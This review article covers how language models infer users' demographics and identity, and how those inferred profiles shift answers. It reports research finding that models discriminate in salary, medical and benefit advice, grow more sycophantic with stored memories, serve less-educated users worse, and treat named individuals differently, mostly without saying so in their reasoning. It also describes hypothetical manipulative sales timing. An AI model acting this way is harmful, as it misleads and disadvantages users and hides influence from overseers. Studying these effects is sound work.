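# Inferred User Profiles in Language Models as a Means of Manipulation and a Signal for Oversight

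## How a language model forms a picture of its user

A language model is a program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on a very large body of writing, then train them further to reply as assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The spelling, vocabulary, topic and tone of a user's message carry hints about the user's age, sex, education, country, mood and purpose. The model's answer can depend on these hints even if the user never meant to give them.

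*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model answers in euros, although the user never named the euro or said where they were. It guessed their location from the landmark, and would have guessed Japan if they had mentioned Tokyo's Shibuya Crossing instead. The latent profile is the set of such guesses that the model holds internally about a user during a conversation.

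### Why predicting text means guessing at the writer

In the first stage of training, the model goes through a passage and at each step assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be a piece of a word). Training then adjusts the model to give more probability to the word that actually came next. That word depends a good deal on who is writing. After "lunch cost me twelve", a pensioner in Lyon will probably write "euros" and a student in Ohio "dollars". A model that can tell them apart from their earlier sentences predicts the next word more accurately, so it can learn to make guesses about the writer without anyone programming it to.

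Probability theory gives the same point in two lines. If w stands for the kind of person writing, then

P(next word | text) = Σ P(next word | text, w) × P(w | text), summed over every w,

and Bayes' rule supplies the last factor: P(w | text) is proportional to P(text | w) × P(w). Take some invented numbers. Suppose 20% of writers live in the eurozone, that one in a hundred of them mentions the Eiffel Tower, and that one in a thousand of everybody else does. After a mention, the probability that the writer lives in the eurozone rises from 20% to about 71%. A neural network probably doesn't carry out this sum explicitly, but one that predicts well has to behave roughly as if it did. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, made the general argument that a model trained only to predict words can come to represent properties of whoever probably wrote them, and that those representations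 then influence what it writes.

A chat message is also text by an unseen author, so a model's ability to infer things about authors carries over to users. There is some direct evidence that this ability predates chat training. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, found that a model's internal state shows whether someone sharing a piece of work wants recognition or criticism, even in base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. Assistant training rewards replies that people rate highly, and Choi and colleagues argue that this pushes a model to work out who is reading. It may also teach the model to treat "the current user" differently from authors in general. *Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, presents this as an untested suspicion.

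### Latent profiles, stored profiles and product classifiers

It is easy to confuse the latent profile with two other things that an AI company may have on its users.

The latent profile is a set of numbers that the model computes from the text it is given, so a fresh conversation with no history starts without one. The user can't see the profile, because reading it requires access to the model's internals. Only the company has that access for a closed model, while anyone with suitable hardware can get it for a model with downloadable weights. Asking the model "where do you think I live?" is a poor substitute, because the answer may not match the guess that shapes its other answers.

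A stored profile is a written record that the product keeps between conversations, such as advertising data or a memory list with the entry "lives in Lyon". The company can read it, and so can the user if the product has a page for it. It lasts until someone deletes it or the company's retention period runs out. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues) describes how this works in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The software puts a logged-in user's e-mail address into the text the model receives, and memory files accumulate facts about the user across sessions.

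A product classifier is a system, separate from the chat model, that labels accounts or messages, often with a score. It might label an account as probably belonging to a minor, or a message as showing distress. The company sees the label, but the user may notice only its effects, such as a stricter content setting. The label may apply to a single message or stay on the account for as long as the company keeps it. The classifier may mark an account as adult while the chat model writes as if to a teenager.

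An assistant's guess about a user can become a saved record. If the assistant saves "lives in France" to memory after the Eiffel Tower conversation, the next conversation starts with that guess as evidence.

### How researchers observe the latent profile

Activations are the lists of numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. The model computes its answer from them, so any information about the user that it uses must be present in them in some form. The numbers are unlabeled, which makes this information hard to identify.

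A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property of the user from the model's activations, whereas an activation decoder describes activations in words. To build a probe for the running example, a researcher would collect conversations with users in France, Japan and the United States, record the activations, and fit a classifier that tells the countries apart. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a separate logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, for each of 13 attributes. A good score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. The score may not reveal much about the model at all, since the words of the conversation might predict the attribute just as well. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) rechecked four influential probing studies, including one on user demographics, by comparing their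 results with what the input text alone predicts. Some of the claims held up, but the text largely explained others.

Steering tests whether the model uses its picture of the user. The researcher changes the activations during a conversation and checks whether the answer changes. A common method is to subtract the average activations for users in France from the average for users in Japan, then add the difference to the model's activations as it runs. If the model now gives the exchange rate in yen, the altered activations affect its answer. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a prototype called TalkTuner that gives users this kind of control. A user can set "gender" to male, for example, and see the chatbot rewrite its reply.

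A revealed belief is what a model's answers imply about the user. If someone asks what to wear to a wedding and the model suggests a dress, it has assumed the user is a woman. Choi and colleagues collect revealed beliefs by adding follow-up questions to a conversation and having a second language model judge what each answer assumes about the user. A single question often isn't enough. If the user asks which currency to use, "euros" is the right answer for both a Paris resident and a Texan on holiday there, but the answer to "where can I renew my driver's licence?" would differ. The choice of question can also bias the result. When the researchers asked versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female.

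All of these methods target the model's assumptions about the user, which may be false. For example, the model may well have a latent profile of the Texan as French. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) found that several models mistook a teenager's formal exam answer for an adult's. Models also make assumptions without evidence. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 neutral questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and asked who had written them. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 named a sex, race, income level, type of area and education level for nearly every question, while GPT-5 almost always declined. The guesses were heavily skewed towards male, White, well-off, urban and educated. Because the researchers asked for a guess, the results show which defaults models use when pressed, but not whether those defaults shape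 their everyday answers.

### How much models infer from ordinary text

The modern work starts with *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023), which used 520 real Reddit profiles labelled by hand for eight attributes. *SPARC* (2026) summarises the finding as showing that models could infer personal information without having memorised the text. Larger models were more accurate.

*Language Models Model Us* tested GPT-3.5 on dating-site essays from 2012, about 300 words per person. The model identified the writer's sex correctly 86% of the time, compared with 50% for a naive baseline. Removing profiles with words that state the writer's sex made almost no difference to this result. The model scored 79% on education, against a baseline of 56%, and 82% on ethnicity, against 60%. On sexual orientation it scored 67%, while answering "straight" every time would have scored 93%.

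That last comparison matters for every number in this field. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), Claude guessed the race of people who had written social media posts with 79% accuracy, but 79% of those people were White, so guessing "White" every time would have been just as accurate. Claude recognised nearly all the White authors and did about as well as chance on everyone else.

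Language models can infer a user's attributes well from a long history of posts. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, now an old model, inferred eight attributes correctly 88.7% of the time on synthetic posts, under a fairly lenient marking scheme. On real Reddit histories, some with thousands of comments, it reached 92% for age and sex. Much of the evidence came from a small share of each user's comments. The tool that Khan and colleagues built to trace each guess to its sources typically cited about 3% of them.

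The most informative recent study is *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026), which is based on the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The researchers removed messages in which people stated their own demographics and gave the rest to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. The table gives weighted F1, a score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

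| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest group | Simple word-and-feature classifier | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Sex | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

For the median user, the model settled on the correct country and sex within the first 5% of the history. The country score probably makes the inference look subtler than it is. The filter looked for statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, so messages that named a city could have stayed in, and the Brazilians in this group can be identified by their use of Portuguese.

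The model correctly identified the gender of 89% of the men and 50% of the women. It placed about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain, and it got the age of everyone over 45 wrong. In its written explanations, it took technical questions as a sign of a man, and technical skill or fluent English as a sign of a Westerner, which probably led to many of these errors. It is therefore likely to misjudge both the gender and the country of a woman in Lahore who asks for help with Linux.

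A single conversation gives a model much less to go on. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used PRISM, a public collection of chats between 1,500 people and 21 models. They asked Kimi K2.6, a strong Chinese model, to infer seven attributes of the user from each conversation, with extended reasoning switched off. It did better than always guessing the most common group on two attributes, sex and English proficiency, and far worse on education. Probes on two smaller models did better than guessing but still scored low. The earlier probes behind TalkTuner reached 94% to 98% accuracy, but on conversations in which a language model played people of a given age or sex, presumably more stereotypically than real people behave. How much a conversation reveals also depends on its subject. In the most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information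 Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), one conversation was enough to infer 15 of 21 attributes correctly, including clinical ones.

Personality is harder to infer than demographics. *Hidden Signals in Language* (Agarwalla and Sayer, 2026) found this in Reddit comments, using classifiers much simpler than a language model. *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) trained small text classifiers on 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users. The classifiers beat chance for some traits in some kinds of chat. For example, accuracy for extraversion was 44% over the baseline in chats about relationships and personal reflection.

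A model can identify some people by name from their writing, without first inferring their demographics. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 single texts with no web access and no list of candidates. It named the author of 55% of some 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had ever been public, and the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. This works for people who have published a lot. Another Claude model, Opus 5.5, did not identify the author of any of 91 stories by unfamiliar writers. When a model does recognize someone, the latent profile can draw on whatever the model has learned about that person. When Zhong and colleagues gave Claude a name and a professional background, it recalled specific achievements for well over half of the famous people they tried.

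A model's picture of its user can range from a few default assumptions to something close to a dossier, and at any level of detail the model can assign high confidence to inferences that are wrong. This raises the questions of how the model, or the company that runs it, can use such a profile to help or harm the user, and what an outsider could learn about the model's conduct by reading it.

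## How the inferred profile changes the answer

A latent profile matters to a user only if it changes what the model writes, and there is good evidence that it can. When researchers edit the profile directly, as in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, the model's answers change. TalkTuner's advice about flights to Hawaii depended on the income level set for the user. Ordinary conversations are harder to study because users' messages differ in many ways at once. In those conversations, researchers have found changes in the facts a model gives, its recommendations, its tone, the effort behind its answers and its willingness to help.

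### Facts

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, looked for such changes using real conversations. They took 8,011 chats from the PRISM collection, along with the 1,396 participants' self-reported age, sex, ethnicity, religion and other characteristics. They then placed each chat, about three exchanges long on average, before each of 534 test questions, so that the question appeared to be the same user's next message. Each question had the same wording for everyone, so any difference in the answers between users had to come from the earlier chat.

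The questions covered medical advice, legal rights, eligibility for US government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. The researchers tested Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, two open-weight models that are now well behind the best. The models had to answer with "Yes", "No" or a number, and the researchers recorded the probability of each answer to the yes/no questions. They compared answers across groups of users, adjusting for the type of conversation and, in most comparisons, for the users' other demographics.

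On 132 political questions, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent, both models gave more liberal answers to women than to men and to Hispanic users than to White users. They gave more conservative answers to Black users than to White users and to older users than to younger ones. Both models were also less likely to tell women than men that they were eligible for government benefits, which is perhaps more worrying because each question contained everything needed to determine eligibility.

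These differences are common but small. In some subjects, answers to women and men, or to Black and White users, differed significantly on more than half of the questions, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. But the average shifts that Kearney and colleagues plot for sex and ethnicity are roughly 0.1 or less in log-odds. A shift of 0.1 would move a 50% chance of "Yes" to 52.5%.

It is also unclear how much of this comes from the model guessing the user's identity. Many PRISM participants had instructions to talk about their values or something controversial, so a model could be responding to opinions they voiced. Some may have stated their sex or ethnicity outright. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that a single PRISM conversation usually reveals little about the user's demographics. The differences between groups are real, but topics and opinions probably account for some of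 them. A matched-prompt test, which changes only the cues about the user, would help separate these explanations.

A user's history can also lead a model to give false answers, even when the model doesn't guess the user's demographics. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes personalised models that answer factual questions in line with what the user has said before, even when the resulting answer is wrong.

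### Recommendations

Kearney and colleagues asked the models medical questions about symptoms, such as whether to see a doctor about a two-day headache. A doctor had confirmed that the right answers did not depend on the user's demographics, but Llama 3 answered Black and White users differently on slightly under half of the questions. Both models tended to recommend medical attention more often to non-White users than to White users, though less often to people of mixed ethnicity. Older people were less likely than younger people to get this advice for the same symptoms, although ordinary caution would suggest the opposite.

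The choice of questions probably makes these effects look more common than they are. For each symptom, the researchers used the version of the question that left the model most uncertain, which is where a small influence is most likely to change the answer. A user with crushing chest pain would presumably get the same advice regardless of the inferred profile.

In the salary task, the models received a job offer and the user's qualifications and had to suggest a starting salary to ask for. They suggested lower salaries to non-White users than to White users, and to older users than to younger ones. Llama 3 suggested higher salaries to women than to men. The largest average difference was just over $400 a year, about 0.4% of a $100,000 salary. That is too little for any one user to notice, though it would add up over many users.

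The two models' biases tended to point the same way on medical questions (correlation 0.68) and political questions (0.81), but in opposite directions on legal ones (−0.52). A result for one model therefore doesn't reliably predict how another will treat the same group.

Open-ended recommendations can vary more between users than yes-or-no answers can. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a written user profile, memories of earlier conversations, both or neither. To study recommendations, they combined 100 requests for advice with 50 varied users and pooled everything the models suggested, about 20 options per request. They then marked which options would be useful to each user and checked which of those the user received. Personalisation narrowed the suggestions, and the researchers' measure of this worsened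 by 41.7% on average. Some narrowing is intended, but the models also left out options that would have been useful. Users can't easily notice this, because they don't see the suggestions that other people get.

### Agreement and tone

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it shouldn't. Knowing more about a user might make this worse, since the model has more to agree with. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park et al., 2025) tested this with 38 American students, who sent a chatbot an average of 90 messages each over two weeks. The researchers then chose ten posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, all from people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They rewrote the posts as questions any student might ask, and gave them to five models with and without information from each participant's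 chats.

The table shows how often the models failed to suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The changes are in percentage points. The memory profile is a summary of the user that a model wrote from their chats.

| Model | No context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
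| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

The details give little support to the idea that models flatter people more as they get to know them. Unrelated synthetic chats, with nothing in them about the user, raised agreement by 5 to 15 points in three of the models. In the two models where the researchers checked, agreement did not depend significantly on how accurately the model could describe the participant's personality. The memory profile also came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain much of its effect.

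Political slant seems to depend more on what the model has inferred. Jain and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini to explain possible policies on ten subjects, such as immigration and taxes. Participants then rated on a four-point scale how close each explanation came to their own views. Adding the chat history made no significant difference on average. But when a model could describe a participant's politics very accurately, its explanations were rated a quarter to half a point closer to that person's views than when it had declined to guess. The study covered only 38 students and two models, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

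*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by researchers at Meta, also finds that the content of the context matters. The researchers used 3,298 messages written to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular fictional user, and counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim needed correction or qualification. Across 14 models, putting the user's profile directly before the message raised sycophantic agreement by 6.97 points. An earlier conversation with a fictional user also raised it, even when that user wasn't the one the message was written for. A long analytical text slightly lowered it, so a long context alone doesn't seem to be enough to raise it.

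The effects are much larger when a product saves a user's mistaken beliefs. In *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user defends a misconception in one conversation, and the model later gets a question on the same subject. The paper reports how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any context. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched 1.6% of the time when it had the full earlier conversation, and 40.2% of the time when it had only the notes saved by Mem0, a commercial memory system. With Mem0, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 5.7% to 41.2% on moral questions, but only from 1.1% to 3.5% on science and medicine.

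This is probably because memory systems save what the user said and leave out the assistant's objection. If a user argues that it's fine to read a partner's messages and the assistant disagrees, the saved note may contain only the user's opinion. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with summaries that covered both sides, the rate of switching on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%. It also fell sharply when the simulated user had admitted the mistake. This form of sycophancy therefore depends heavily on how a company builds its stored profiles, so the company can reduce it without retraining the model.

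Newer models may also be less sycophantic in general. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, though its replies are slightly more often too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. That comparison doesn't show how Sonnet 5 behaves with a memory system like Mem0.

Tone can change even when the substance of an answer doesn't. In *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025) gave four models 300 real accounts of emotional experiences and varied the narrator's age, gender and culture. In one example, the reply to a man from an English-speaking country focused on solving his problem, while the reply to a woman from a Confucian culture referred more to her cultural background. When the researchers varied one attribute at a time, the models' replies were less empathetic to people from Confucian cultures than to any other group. Combining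 attributes often weakened these patterns and sometimes reversed them. The prompts stated who the user was and asked for a reply suited to that person, so the effect could well be smaller when a model only infers the profile.

Models also bring up personal details where they don't belong. Wang and colleagues found that models did this when answering questions that had nothing to do with the user, and their measure of the problem worsened by 45.9% on average when the models had profiles or memories. A user may not want their health mentioned in the answer to a general-knowledge question, even if the reply is accurate.

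### Effort and willingness to help

Some users may get worse answers. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, found that three leading models of the time were less accurate and less truthful, and refused more often, for users with weaker English, less education or origins outside the United States. More recently, however, *Lost in Translation* (2026) found that models mostly handled imperfect English well, but that poorly organised requests with a limited vocabulary tended to get replies with the same weaknesses. This matters for people who use a model because they find it hard to write a good e-mail in English.

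Whether a model refuses a request also depends partly on what it infers about the user's intent. The user's identity can affect refusals too, even when it is irrelevant to the request. In a study that the research organisation Transluce published in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues ran Claude with 280 user identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 invented ordinary Americans. The model saw the user's e-mail address, a folder with their name and a memory file that gave their name and occupation or employer.

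The researchers paired each identity with the same 100 or so items in each of four tasks. Claude had to choose what to do in an ethical dilemma and say how confident it was that it would really act that way, estimate its chance of solving a very hard exam question, grade an assistant's answer, and respond to a borderline request, such as one asking how to create a convincing hoax for educational purposes. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for grading and Claude Sonnet 5 for the other three tasks.

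On average, the well-known AI figures made little difference. Compared with ordinary users, they lowered Claude's confidence in its own conduct by 1.4 percentage points, its estimated chance of solving hard problems by 1.5 points, and grades by 0.11 on a ten-point scale. The invented colleagues produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so part of the effect comes from the employer.

The shifts for particular people were much larger. With Amanda Askell, who leads the work on Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence in its own conduct fell by 5.0 points. It was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests with suspicion, for example by questioning her motives, and 8.1 points more likely to give her what she asked for. The model was 14 points more likely to treat the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of the AI industry, with suspicion and 13 points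 less likely to give her substantive help. On borderline requests, Sonnet 5 also reasoned before answering more often for Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind (51% of the time), than for ordinary users (19%).

Probably nobody trained Claude to do this. Other models show the effect too. In a comparison of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence in their own conduct for Askell than for ordinary users, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. But the identities that produce the largest shifts vary between models. When Zhong and colleagues repeated the experiment with all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the largest overall shift was for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, and Askell came 45th. GLM-5.2 also showed no significant differences in suspicion between individuals. In pilot tests on Claude, identity tended to have no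 effect on tasks with clear-cut answers, which suggests that it matters most where the model has to use its judgement.

This influence rarely appears in the model's written reasoning. The researchers searched 14,066 trials, concentrating on the identities with the largest shifts, and found a reference to who the user was in 118 of them, or 0.84%. They could see only summaries of Sonnet's reasoning, so they may have missed some references. Other models differ widely. In the runs with Askell's identity, Gemini 3.5 Flash mentioned the user in 63% of its reasoning, whereas the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%. About four-fifths of the average drop in confidence remained when Sonnet 5's reasoning was turned off, so most of that drop doesn't depend on written reasoning.

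## Telling useful adaptation from discrimination and manipulation

Treating users differently can be useful. If users in Paris and Tokyo ask for the dollar's exchange rate, a model that quotes it in pounds to both treats them equally and helps neither. But giving two people with the same qualifications different salary advice because of their ethnicity is discrimination. Most tailoring falls somewhere between these cases.

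### The case for personalisation

A company could try to avoid the problem by giving everyone the same answer, but that answer would still suit some people better than others. If the defaults that Panda and colleagues found also shape everyday answers, a model that doesn't adapt to its users will best serve well-off, educated White men from cities.

*The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for adapting to the user. Companies train assistants on ratings from a fairly small group of people, whose tastes then become the default for everyone else. With personalisation, users would spend less effort explaining what they want and have more say over how the assistant behaves. Kirk and colleagues also list many risks, including dependence, loss of privacy and polarisation, so they propose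 tiered limits. Governments rule some behaviour out for everyone, companies add their own restrictions, and users adjust the assistant within what is left.

To serve people who differ, a model can adapt to each one, or it can set out the range of reasonable answers and let the user choose, as Sorensen, Moore and colleagues point out in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). The second approach requires no guess about the user, so it is attractive when that guess would be unreliable. In *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues add that an assistant someone talks to for months can change what that person wants, so giving users what they prefer is no longer a neutral goal.

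### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for its models, gives an example. A user asks the model to score a proof of Pythagoras's theorem out of five, first as the work of a student called Mike and then as the work of a student called Maria. If the model gives Mike 5 and Maria 4.5, the difference is due to the name alone.

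Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when the rule puts one group at a disadvantage without a good enough reason. *Lost in Translation* reports that badly written requests tend to get badly written replies. This may be an example, because the tendency applies to every user but probably harms people with less schooling more.

Latent profiles make direct and indirect discrimination hard to tell apart. Suppose a model writes worse cover letters for users whose English is imperfect. It may have inferred that the user is an immigrant and lowered its standard, which would be direct discrimination. Or it may have matched the style of the request, which would be indirect. The letters could be identical in both cases, but the company responsible for the model would need to fix a different problem in each.

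### What counts as manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. Persuasion instead offers reasons the person can weigh, while coercion removes the acceptable alternatives, which the victim can hardly fail to notice. The definition applies readily to latent user profiles, because they are hidden and may well contain such a weakness, for example that the user is lonely or bad with money.

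Manipulation between people is usually deliberate, though, and it isn't clear that a language model intends anything. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find that definitions of manipulation depend on four concepts:

- Incentive: the system's training rewards it for influencing people in this way.
- Intent: the system behaves as if it were pursuing the influence, whether or not it has anything like a human purpose.
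- Covertness: the person doesn't know or understand how the system is influencing them.
- Harm: the person ends up worse off.

A shopping assistant trained to maximise sales may learn to offer discounts just after a customer has written something sad, if that is when they sell best. The assistant has an incentive to do this, customers don't know about it, and some will regret what they bought. Intent is doubtful, because nobody planned this and the model may only have learned a correlation. A definition of manipulation that requires intent might therefore exclude this case, even though the lack of intent does not protect the customer. For oversight, intent is probably the least useful of the four criteria, because it is the hardest to establish.

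Critics also dispute that manipulation must be covert, since a guilt trip can be manipulative even if the target sees exactly what is going on. *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (Klenk, 2022) argues that manipulators are distinguished by using whatever works without caring whether it gives the other person good reasons. That is a fair description of a system that a company has optimised for clicks or approval.

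### Four criteria

These definitions suggest four criteria for judging a tailored answer: relevance, endorsement, interest and openness.

An attribute is relevant if changing it alone would change the correct answer. Sex is relevant to a question about iron, because US guidelines recommend 18 mg a day for women aged 19 to 50 and 8 mg for men. Ethnicity wasn't relevant to the headache question in Kearney and colleagues' study.

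Relevance depends on what the user asked. Pay gaps between ethnic groups are real, so a model might predict a user's next job offer more accurately if it took ethnicity into account. But someone who asks what salary to request wants a figure that reflects their qualifications, not that prediction, and a lower figure would help keep the gap in place.

Even a relevant attribute is only useful if the model guesses it correctly. Let p be the probability that the guess is right, G the benefit of a correctly tailored answer over a general one, and L the harm of a wrongly tailored one. Tailoring helps on average only if

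p × G > (1 − p) × L, or equivalently p > L / (G + L).

If a wrong guess does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the model needs to be more than 80% sure before acting on it. In Zaman and Garimella's data, Llama 3.3 correctly identified only half of the women. An iron recommendation based on its guesses could have given many of the other women less than half of the iron they need. Stating the recommended amounts for both women and men avoids this problem and adds only one line.

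Choi and colleagues propose, as a rule of thumb, that tailoring is likely to be legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. They intend the rule to separate models that gain approval by being useful from models that exploit gaps in the user's judgement. "Fully informed" presumably means knowing what the model inferred, what it would otherwise have answered and what difference that made.

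No real user knows all this, so applying the rule means estimating what they would think if they did. Influence can also change what people approve of. A user who has been flattered for a year may sincerely want more flattery, and it isn't obvious whether their current opinion should count for more than the one they held a year ago. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight ways of handling such changes in preferences. Each either left room for undesirable influence or made the system too cautious.

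Interest refers to whose goal the change serves. OpenAI gives the example of a user on ChatGPT's free plan who is thinking of upgrading, needs only coding hints and help with e-mails, and mentions that money is tight. A good reply uses those details to explain that the free plan may be enough, while a bad one tells the user to upgrade. The user's interests and the company's often coincide, so it helps to ask whether the model would have made the same change if the company gained nothing from it.

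Openness means that the tailoring would still work if the model disclosed it. "I've given the figure for women under 50; tell me if that's wrong" works at least as well as the bare figure, since the user can correct the assumption. "I'm showing you this offer now because you seem unhappy" would put most people off.

The table applies the criteria to five cases.

| Case | Relevance | Endorsement | Interest | Openness | Judgement |
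|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron intake by sex | Yes, for adults up to about 50 | Yes, if the guess is right | The user's | Works better when disclosed | Useful |
| Simpler words for a child | To the wording, but not to the facts | Usually, though a teenager may feel patronised | The child's | Mostly still works | Useful if nothing important goes missing |
| Lower salary advice by ethnicity | No | No | Possibly the employer's | Fails, because the user would ask for more | Direct discrimination |
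| Agreement with a user's politics | Not to factual questions | Many users might approve | The user's enjoyment, and perhaps the company's revenue | Partly works | Sycophancy, and manipulation if it exploits the user's wish for approval |
| Purchase prompt timed to a low mood | No, the product is worth the same | No | The seller's | Fails | Manipulation |

In the salary case, unlike the purchase prompt, the company behind the model gains nothing. Probably nobody intended the differences that Kearney and colleagues measured, so a reviewer who looked only for hidden motives would miss them.

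Politics is the hardest of the five. If a user cares about farming, a model can reasonably start with a trade policy's effect on farms, but it shouldn't change its estimate of that effect to suit the user's party. The ratings that Jain and colleagues collected for political explanations don't distinguish a change in emphasis from a change in the facts stated.

### Where the criteria conflict

Flattery can pass the tests of endorsement and openness while failing the other two. Some people want to hear that their poems are wonderful, and would still want it if they knew the praise was automatic. Telling people that praise is automatic may not weaken its effect. In *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), Fogg and Nass had 41 people work on a task with a computer, which praised some of them. Those who knew the praise had nothing to do with their performance enjoyed it about as much as those who thought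 it was sincere. The experiment was small and long predates today's chatbots, but it is a reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

When a model gives stereotyped answers, a user's approval can't rule out discrimination. A woman who asks what to wear to a wedding may be happy with a list of dresses. If a model suggests nursing to girls and engineering to boys with the same marks, each student might also like the suggestion and find nothing wrong with the explanation that it suits people like them. The harm shows up only when someone compares the two groups.

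Sometimes a user asks for tailored influence. In another of OpenAI's examples, a 41-year-old father of two daughters is leaning towards a candidate and asks ChatGPT to change his mind. The recommended reply gives him information on his interests and the general arguments for the other candidate, but no persuasion tailored to him. His request meets the criteria of endorsement and openness because he made it openly. OpenAI declines because anyone could otherwise pose as the person they wanted to manipulate and collect the arguments. This is a sensible precaution against third parties, although it gives honest users less than they asked for.

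Harmless tailoring can also depend on the model not explaining it. If someone asks whether the tooth fairy is real, OpenAI wants the model to stay vague in case the user is a child or a parent with a child listening, and explaining the vagueness would give the answer away.

An adaptation can also serve a user's interests without the user endorsing it. A user who is fed up with missing promotions plans to quit tomorrow and asks for a resignation letter. ChatGPT has stored information that the user is saving for a home and wants a stable income. OpenAI wants the model to mention these goals before it drafts anything, and counts simply writing the letter as a violation. Many people would later be grateful for the reminder, but some would find it intrusive, and the stored goals may be out of date. The reminder is easier to defend because the user can see which goals the model is relying on and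 tell it to go ahead.

No fixed ranking of the criteria settles all of these cases, but the kind of content helps determine which criterion should take priority. For facts, figures and eligibility, relevance should come first even if the user would prefer another answer. For tone and format, the user's approval is usually enough. Interest and openness matter most when someone else stands to gain from the user's decision, as with purchases and votes.

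### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

OpenAI makes a similar division in its *Model Spec*, which gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation. Users and developers (the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models) can override a user-level rule, but only explicitly. Context or the user's history can be enough to override a guideline.

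A latent profile is made of implicit cues, so on a plain reading it can change only guideline-level behaviour, such as how formal or warm a reply is. The rules against lying and sycophancy are user-level, so a model may flatter someone who explicitly asks for it, but not because it infers that they want it. Root-level rules forbid models from favouring people by demographic details or protected traits when helping with decisions, unless the law or the context requires it. They also forbid targeted political manipulation and relationships that weaken a user's ties to other people. For its own consumer products, OpenAI adds that personalisation should never override anything above guideline level.

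Developers have more freedom. They can explicitly switch off user-level rules, including the default of presenting political questions objectively, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know they have done so. The root rule against pursuing revenue covers OpenAI and other language-model providers, but not a shop that uses the model to sell its goods. In one example of correct behaviour, a store's assistant steers a customer back to the store's own products. A store that told the assistant to wait until the customer felt low before promoting its products would presumably breach OpenAI's commitment not to let its models be used for manipulation, but that commitment is much less specific than the rule on revenue.

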